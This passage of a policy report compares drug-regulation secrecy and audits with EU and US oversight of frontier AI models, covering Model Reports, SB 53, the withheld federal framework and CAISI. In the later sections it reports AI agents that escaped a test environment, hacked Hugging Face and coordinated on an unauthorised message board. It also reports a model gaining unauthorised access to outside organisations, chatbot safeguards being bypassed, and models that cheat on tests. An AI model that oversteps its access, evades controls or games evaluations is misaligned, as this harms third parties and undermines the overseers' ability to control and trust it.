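Investigations like this need political support. Two Democratic committee chairs began this one, and their staff published the report on 29 December 2022, days before Republicans took control of the House.

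### Europe's ombudsman and auditors

The European Ombudsman can open an inquiry without a complaint. In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, opened one into the advice that EMA gives companies before they apply. EMA receives 500 to 600 requests for such advice a year, according to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency*, and keeps the content confidential at least until it has assessed the medicine. The worry was that an expert who had advised a company on the design of its trial might later be reluctant to find fault with that trial.

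The European Ombudsman's 2019 *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* reports that in about 10% of the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the two lead assessors had also led the agency's advice to the company on the same medicine. In one case each year, both had. EMA answered that experts in some fields are scarce and that its committees decide collectively. It also said that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% of all applicants.

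Those figures fit EMA's claim that advice leads to better trials, but they would also fit a committee that is lenient towards trials it helped to design. The inquiry could not distinguish between these explanations. It relied on EMA's written reply, two meetings and a public consultation, and did not compare how individual assessors had treated medicines they had advised on. When EMA objected that some of the statistics requested would take too much work to produce, the Ombudsman's staff agreed to use other sources, such as EMA's annual reports. This inquiry was lighter than the one into the slimming drugs, in which the Ombudsman's office had inspected the disputed study reports itself.

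O'Reilly suggested that at least one of the two lead assessors should have had no prominent role in the advice, and that EMA should publish a log of its contacts with the company, including the experts' names. An ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. But EMA began to include a summary of the advice in its assessment reports while the inquiry was still open, so the scrutiny itself may have had some effect.

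The European Court of Auditors checks how EU bodies spend money and can also write special reports on specific questions. The law firm VBB (2025) complains that the auditors interpret this power as extending far beyond finance. They have examined EMA's part in preventing medicine shortages, and the European Court of Auditors (2024) concluded that EMA and the EU's disease control agency had generally managed the pandemic well, although neither was fully prepared for it. These audits covered EMA's performance but not whether it had judged a particular medicine's trials correctly.

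### Late and few

Audits seldom come in time to affect the decisions they examine. Congress reported on aducanumab 18 months after its approval, and the inspector general reported after three and a half years. By then Biogen had pulled the drug, in January 2024, according to the health care management journal AJMC (2025). The investigations could improve later reviews but could not help patients who had already taken the drug.

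These audits also tend to follow a scandal, as with aducanumab, so auditors might never examine a bad approval that didn't cause one. The inspector general partly addressed this by selecting half of the sample at random, though a larger random portion would have made the audit more informative.

Auditors also need protection from the governments they examine. In January 2025, the month HHS OIG published its findings, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the health department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

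Even so, audits and published study reports catch different problems. No clinical study report would have revealed the unrecorded calls with Biogen or the paragraph that moved from one author's section to the other's. But none of these investigators went through case report forms, so they would have missed a problem like the one in Study 329.

### AI reviews remain unaudited

No audit body appears to have published an examination of a government's confidential review of an AI model. Recent audits involving AI have covered other subjects. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that an inspector general criticised how the US tax service documents data checks for the AI systems it uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, tested AI products rather than the officials who review them. Investigators got round the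 safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained workable attack plans from all of them.

Several bodies do have the power to audit AI oversight offices. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers the department's bureaus (Commerce OIG, *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce*, 2026). One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs CAISI. The GAO and congressional committees could also examine CAISI. In Europe, the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Court of Auditors and the Ombudsman could both look into its work. The Ombudsman has already ruled on access to the social network X's risk report. The National Audit Office could examine the UK AI Security Institute.

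An audit of CAISI, the U.S. centre for AI safety, might run into the same trouble as the aducanumab audit. Its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce inspector general has no authority over the White House, which has no inspector general of its own. If White House officials influenced a finding by telephone, the centre's files might not show it.

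Speed would be harder to fix. An audit that took as long as the inspector general's would describe models that hardly anyone still used. If the testers had kept records, a quicker audit could check which version of a model they received, how long they had to test it, and whether anyone changed their conclusions after talking to the developer. It could report its findings without publishing any dangerous transcripts.

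## What EU law keeps confidential about frontier AI models

The developer of a frontier model explains the model's risks to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. An auditor checking how the EU supervises the model would probably start with this report. Researchers and journalists might want to read it too, but the rules guarantee them at most a summary.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. These are dangers that come with high capability and could spread widely, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A voluntary code, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. The Model Report comes from its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon,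 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. It does not list Meta. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

### What the AI Office receives

A company that has signed the Code needs a safety framework before it releases a new model. This standing document sets out how much risk the company will accept and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it.

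The company then writes the Model Report for this particular model. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and what instructions it runs under
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
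- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards, their limitations and the protection against theft
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

Much of this resembles a clinical study report. The company must also compare the model's risks with its safeguards on and its risks when testers have drawn out its full ability. The AI Office can therefore see whether the company considers the model safe because it is weak or because filters restrict it, in which case anyone who bypasses the filters removes that safety.

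The AI Office gets much less raw evidence than the FDA, which receives patient-level data. It may get only five transcripts from an evaluation with thousands. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a test, the chance that five random samples all miss the cheating is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The office would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The Code partly makes up for this. The company must add any transcript that materially affected its view of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. The office could do so routinely, but it would need enough staff to read the transcripts, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate. The company also draws the samples itself, so the office has to trust that they are random.

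The Model Report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators. Under the Code, however, this is subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so a developer's contract with an evaluator could keep the evaluator's report from the AI Office. The developer would still have to disclose the relevant results. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the developer must justify that.

The AI Office gets the Model Report by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the report up to 15 business days after release, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify accepting the risks and describe any changes to the wider risks. It does not have to include the evaluation results, so people could be using a model for three weeks before the office sees them. The office does not have to approve the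 report before release, whereas the FDA must approve a new drug before it can be sold.

The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The Code does not limit this exception to European law, so an American developer might have to remove passages that are secret under US law.

The company must also keep the report current. It must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. Each update lists what changed and why. An outsider with two versions could see, for example, that the company had dropped a claim about its safeguards after a serious incident.

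### What goes into the public summary

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards.

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the Code requires for the public |
|---|---|---|
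| Safety framework | Full text, within five business days of approval | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later | Summary, if necessary |
| Sample transcripts | At least five per relevant evaluation, more on request | Nothing |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing |
| Serious incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

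The word "necessary" is open to interpretation. A company could argue that the public does not need a summary to assess the risk because the AI Office has the full report. A biosecurity researcher could answer that outsiders may spot a weak test that a small office missed. The researcher's argument is stronger, since independent scientists have found faults in drug trials that regulators had already reviewed. But Measure 10.2 does not specify who settles such a dispute, and in practice the company makes the first decision. The company need not publish a summary if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full process.

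When a company does publish, its summary has to include "high-level descriptions" of the risk results and the safeguards. A system card could meet this requirement, because the Code prescribes no format. Some system cards go far beyond it, but a company might write only that its model stayed below the threshold for biological risk and that filters block dangerous requests. A reader would not learn the score, how long the testers tried, or how near the model came to the threshold, although the AI Office's copy would include all of this.

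Measure 10.2 also does not provide for anyone to check what developers remove from their summaries, as the European Medicines Agency does with trial reports. An AI developer decides what is commercially sensitive, and it need not mark where it cut something. Two companies that found the same danger could publish very different summaries, and readers might conclude that the more candid company had the more dangerous model.

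### Whom Article 78 binds

Article 78 of the AI Act covers information that companies send to the AI Office under the Code. The article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in that work. This protects trade secrets, source code, inspections, legal proceedings and public security.

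Article 78 restricts the people who receive a Model Report, but does not stop the developer from publishing it. An AI Office official who thought a public summary misleading could not simply post the original. Article 78 makes an exception for disclosures that the EU's trade secrets directive allows, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. A developer's employee could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that a bad result was missing from the Model Report, but the public would not necessarily find out.

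Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects "confidential business information" without listing what this includes or setting a date when the protection ends. By contrast, the EU's food safety rules list what a company may ask to keep secret, and Canada ends the confidentiality of most clinical trial results once it has decided on a drug. Under Article 78, the results of testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could stay confidential long after the company has withdrawn the model.

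Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. This sensibly protects the data from hackers, but it could hinder an audit several years later. The Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their safeguards and tests, including test results, for at least ten years after release, but not necessarily every transcript.

Despite the secrecy rules, the Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. It may also issue warnings, which could tell the public that a model was dangerous without giving the evidence.

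### Testing the model itself

The AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission adopted it on 20 July and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This can include the source code, the machines that run the model, and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer may not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation, such as capping testers at a few attempts. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logs of what the testers do, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer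 might learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

In principle, these powers make testers much less dependent on a developer's cooperation. A testing team with the model's weights could rerun a disputed evaluation with more attempts or better tools, though it would still need the computing power and skill to do so.

The rules on experts are meant to keep them independent without excluding everyone who knows the subject. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable, since many of the people who can test these models learned how by working for or with developers. The developer may object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent.

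The Commission's experts must keep what they see confidential, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish their findings. If the experts got a much higher score than the developer reported, the public might not hear of it unless the Commission announced it or took action.

If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer gets access to the case file, which may include other companies' secrets. The developer receives redacted copies of the documents the Commission relies on. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not show it to the developer that hired them. The EU therefore has a way to let outsiders study secret AI documents under strict terms, but it uses it to protect the developer's right to defend itself, and the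 regulation gives researchers and journalists no similar access.

The same chapter lets the Commission demand reasons for each claim of secrecy and treat information as non-confidential if the company misses the deadline. The Commission may also disclose a business secret for an overriding interest, after giving the owner a week to object. These rules are close to European drug practice, but they apply to documents the Commission obtained for proceedings that could end in a fine, not to a Model Report that a company submits in the ordinary way.

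Even the AI Act's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, has to ask for documents. Under the panel's rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the AI Office decides whether a request is necessary and proportionate, and it must tell the panel why if it refuses.

### The first requests for information

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It still prefers these talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talks may get results faster than legal action, but they give the public even less information.

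The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

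Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the developers, and said the Commission had left out some companies because it had been in close contact with them for months. Mondaq (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the recipients.

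That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It is unclear whether those documents included Model Reports, or whether the companies received new requests after August.

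If the account is right, a regulator that can see far more than the public still lacked the information to judge what had happened. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. A company has to give the AI Office a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, but a model can do damage during testing. The Code does ask signatories to assess risks throughout development and to report serious incidents. After a serious hack, for example, the company must submit a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

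Neither the full questions nor the companies' replies appear to be public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office described its enforcement work to an advisory forum on 16 November. Outsiders still cannot tell which companies answered fully. A company that ignores a request can expect another one and then a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover. The announcement of a fine might therefore be the first public sign that an answer was inadequate.

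### Could a citizen obtain a Model Report?

The EU's general right of access to documents covers the Model Reports that the AI Office holds. No dispute over a request for a Model Report appears to have reached the courts or the Ombudsman yet. The closest precedent is a journalist's request for a risk report by the social network X.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to produce a yearly report assessing the risks they create. They send the report to the Commission and must publish it, with some redactions allowed, within three months of receiving an independent audit. X sent its first report in September 2023, and a journalist asked the Commission for it later that month. The Commission refused, arguing that it could presume the whole report confidential without examining the contents, because release would harm X's commercial interests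 and an investigation the Commission had since opened.

The EU courts allow such presumptions for some types of file, including those on mergers, state aid and fraud investigations. In the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, Teresa Anjinho explained that the laws behind those procedures put secrecy first and give the public no access to the file. The Digital Services Act, however, requires publication even during an investigation. X could not expect total secrecy for a report it had to publish, so Anjinho concluded that the Commission should have examined the text and considered what it could release.

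The Commission rejected this recommendation. It said that release would damage trust with the platforms and deprive them of their right to redact, and that the journalist's wish to scrutinise X was a private interest. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), Anjinho answered that the law obliges platforms to cooperate whether or not they trust the Commission, and that the public has a growing interest in learning about such risks in time. She closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration.

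Her main argument does not apply well to a Model Report. The AI Act does not require developers to publish one, and the Code provides for a summary only where necessary. Article 78 and the rules on access to the file also look more like the merger rules than the platform rules. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case for presuming a Model Report confidential than it had with X.

Her other arguments apply better to AI. AI developers also have to cooperate by law, so the appeal to trust is no stronger for them. The public interest is at least as great when the risk is a biological weapon. The Court of Justice held in the PTC case on trial reports that a presumption of confidentiality is optional, so the AI Office could choose to assess a Model Report passage by passage.

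If it did, the requester would probably get part of the document. The company could hardly claim harm from releasing a result already in its system card. Its training methods and plans for the next six months would normally stay secret as commercial information. Release of its justification for accepting the risks is harder to predict and would depend largely on how specifically the company could explain the harm.

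Transcripts that are dangerous to release would be the hardest to obtain. EU access law protects both commercial interests and public security, but an overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh only the commercial interests. If releasing a transcript would endanger the public, a request for it would be refused even if the requester showed that it was essential for checking the company's claims.

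Even a successful request might come too late to be useful. The X case took more than two and a half years, and the journalist did not get the redacted passages, because the Ombudsman cannot order their release. The European Parliament's *Public access to documents* (2026) notes that the Commission missed its legal deadline in 85% of reviewed cases. However, 60% of people who asked the Commission to reconsider a refusal in 2024 got at least part of what they wanted.

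A requester can also go to the General Court, which can annul a refusal. Two cases pending there in November 2025 challenged the Commission's new access rules, which include a presumption that files under the Digital Services Act are confidential. If the Court upheld that presumption for reports that platforms have to publish, it would be harder to argue against a similar presumption for Model Reports.

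## What US law and policy keep confidential about frontier AI models

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so developers do not have to send a federal agency anything like the EU's Model Report. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain risks or incidents to state officials. The federal government reviews some models before release under a voluntary framework that it has refused to publish.

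### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

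These large developers must publish two documents, according to an analysis of the final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). One is a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside testers and how it protects the model from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The company must comply with its framework, so California's attorney general can enforce what it has published.

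The other document is a transparency report, due by the time the company releases a new model. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

SB 53 sets no standard for how much detail these summaries need, so they can be as vague as those under the EU's Code of Practice. A developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

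Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU's Code has no such rule. But a transparency report only has to summarise the risk assessments, so a developer can avoid having to explain a redaction by summarising an embarrassing result more vaguely.

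### What only the state sees

A developer may use a new model internally long before releasing it, and the model can cause harm during that time, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face.

SB 53 treats these risks differently from those of a released model. The company's published framework must describe how it manages them in general. The company sends summaries of its assessments of the actual risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

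An earlier draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. Legislators removed this duty before the final vote, along with several others that opponents disliked. They also dropped yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The public would have learned little from the audits, because the auditor would have sent the attorney general only a high-level summary, which the draft also exempted from public records requests.

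Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office keeps these reports confidential too, but may share them with other officials.

Most categories in the legal definition of a critical safety incident require that somebody has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. As far as is known, the Hugging Face hack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused anything like $1 billion of damage. It would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could have a serious security failure and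 reasonably conclude that it did not have to file an incident report with the state.

The public will get some information from yearly reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employee whistleblowers. If developers reported six incidents in a year, readers might learn the number and roughly what happened, but could not connect any incident with a particular model's system card. The yearly reports do not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

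### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. The amendments became law in March 2026. As in California, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but New York gives them only 72 hours to report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

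New York also creates an office for this work in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office may matter more than the shorter deadline because it will assess frontier developers, whereas California sends its confidential summaries to an emergency agency.

New York's office must publish a report every year. Its first report is unlikely before 2028 because the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day California's first reports are due.

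### The unpublished federal framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials were to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners.

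This section of the order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence. But ten days later, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended its two most advanced models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau had never used this power to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June. That same month, OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request. These events suggest what the government might do if a developer turns down the voluntary framework.

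Officials finished the framework by the deadline, 1 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official would not say what was in the final version, and told reporters that having unclassified documents "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that companies outside the process and US allies could not see it.

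Some of the framework's contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects press reports that the framework applies only to closed models, not openly released ones, whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. The reports do not explain what would happen if the reviewers found something alarming.

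In drug regulation, secrecy mainly covers the evidence about a product. The FDA publishes its application rules, its deadlines and the format of a study report, so someone who cannot read a dossier still knows what it should contain and what the FDA is supposed to do with it. With the federal AI framework, outsiders cannot read the rules either, so they could not tell whether a reviewer had skipped a step.

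### The lawsuit over 60 pages

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as a slide towards authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August 2026. It also asked who was taking part and what the framework's legal basis was. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group asked the court to speed up the request, arguing that new models appear every few weeks or months and that the review rules would be out of date by the time an ordinary case ended.

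In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the White House offices, replied for all four defendants that they had found 30 records (60 pages) and would withhold all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter.

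| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption could still apply, because an agency can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, but a judge may want to know when and why the document's status changed.

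Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. Here the government relies on a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it. It is not obvious how that law covers a set of rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 protects internal discussions, legal advice and communications with the president. The draft order is a fairly typical example, since it includes officials' discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. The framework fits less well, because courts generally do not let agencies use the protection for internal discussions to withhold a policy they have adopted, and officials had already shown the framework to companies. The government may have a better chance with the protection for presidential communications, which is broader and can cover finished documents.

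The claim under exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, looks stronger. The government says it drew the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Companies usually keep such lists private, which is much of what the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* test requires. But that argument would not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

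The government cited the draft order as its record of the framework's legal basis. It may be entitled to withhold that draft, but the public does not know what authority the government is claiming. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* pointed out that the refusal came despite the September agreement. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions.

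### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, was the public's main source of federal findings about AI models. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. The order came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

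Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to allow the centre's research to be published where possible (Senator Budd's office (2026)). He valued the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which had exposed serious security weaknesses in the Chinese ones. In August a House Democrat, Ro Khanna, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing documents about the centre's testing agreements with companies (Khanna (2026)).

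The halt may not be total, since Khanna's letter also cites an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the centre and the UK AI Security Institute. But Khanna complained in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) that the centre no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship by Chinese models. These findings seem to be among the least dangerous to release, because nobody could build a weapon from knowing that a model avoids certain topics in Chinese politics. The security explanation therefore does not account for everything the centre no longer publishes.

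The centre has also become less separate from the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. It was Cairncross's office that refused Protect Democracy's request.

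Critics of the new arrangement told ABC News that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true. When the centre published its reports, readers could look for signs of pressure, such as a conclusion that did not match the scores. Without the reports, they would have to rely on leaks, whistleblowers or a later audit.

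### Is the secrecy justified?

The government said in its letter to Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It has not explained the danger publicly, but the danger is easy to see for some of the material. If a developer knew the exact test tasks and threshold, it could train a model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service would learn which kinds of attack American officials worry about most, and perhaps which ones they do not test for. Hackers with a list of trusted partners would know where to look for a powerful model before its release.

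Critics mostly accept that the tests should stay secret. Protect Democracy says it wants the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the way the government selects them, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the most important technology in the world. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* criticizes the framework because only the participating companies can read it and because, judging by the leaks, it does not address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

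Secrecy can also harm security. Independent researchers who studied the Hugging Face hack cannot know whether the government's review would catch a model that behaves the same way, so they cannot point out the gap if it would not.

Within about six weeks of that hack, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI models, published their own analysis the same day. From about 1,300 transcripts, the two groups worked out how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and found that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The review was voluntary, since OpenAI had invited both groups, but it shows that experts can publish a detailed account of dangerous behaviour soon after it happens.

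The government has a good case for hiding test tasks and thresholds, and a reasonable one for hiding some partners' names. It has a weak case for hiding ordinary procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it, how officials choose partners and whether a developer can appeal. Some of the framework's seven pages may be sensitive, but probably not every paragraph is.

### A confidential file for models in medical devices

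In August 2026 the FDA raised the idea of a confidential master file for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other companies build into their products, when they are used in medical devices. The FDA already accepts master files from firms that supply materials and components to device makers.

Suppose a company sells software that uses a large AI developer's model to draft reports on chest X-rays. The FDA may want to know how the developer trained and tested the model, but the developer does not want to tell the software company. The developer could send the information directly to the FDA in a master file and give the software company a letter that lets FDA reviewers consult the file. The software company would refer to the file in its application without reading it. Other device makers could refer to the same file.

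This would give reviewers evidence they might not otherwise get, and spare the developer from submitting it again for every product. But the public might learn very little, because the device maker usually writes the 510(k) summary and would not know what was in the file. If a hospital asked the device maker why the model sometimes missed a collapsed lung, it might not be able to answer.

A master file also suits a plastic or a battery better than an AI model, because a supplier may use the same plastic for years, while an AI developer can replace a model within months. The FDA reads a master file when an application refers to it, but does not approve the file itself. The arrangement would work for AI only if the developer had to report changes to the model and somebody then checked whether the devices using it still worked.

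### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require models to be approved before release, as new drugs are, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under either proposal, officials would see much more, but the public might not. Unless Congress orders the regulator to publish what it receives, exemption 4 would probably protect most of the unpublished results developers hand over.

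## Which parts of drug review fit frontier AI and which do not

Several prominent people have proposed approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate panel for a licensing agency in 2023. In October 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering a process in which new models would have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). But the order President Trump signed four weeks later ruled out compulsory licensing.

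### The case for the drug model

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine without trials, so it pays for research it might otherwise skip. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes this argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In 1937 a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 that they also worked. Turner's study of antidepressants supports Kapczynski's argument, since the FDA had results from trials that journals never published.

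The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and recommended in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators approve the most capable general-purpose models before release. The proposal would require developers to show that a model was safe, rather than leaving the public to show that it had done harm.

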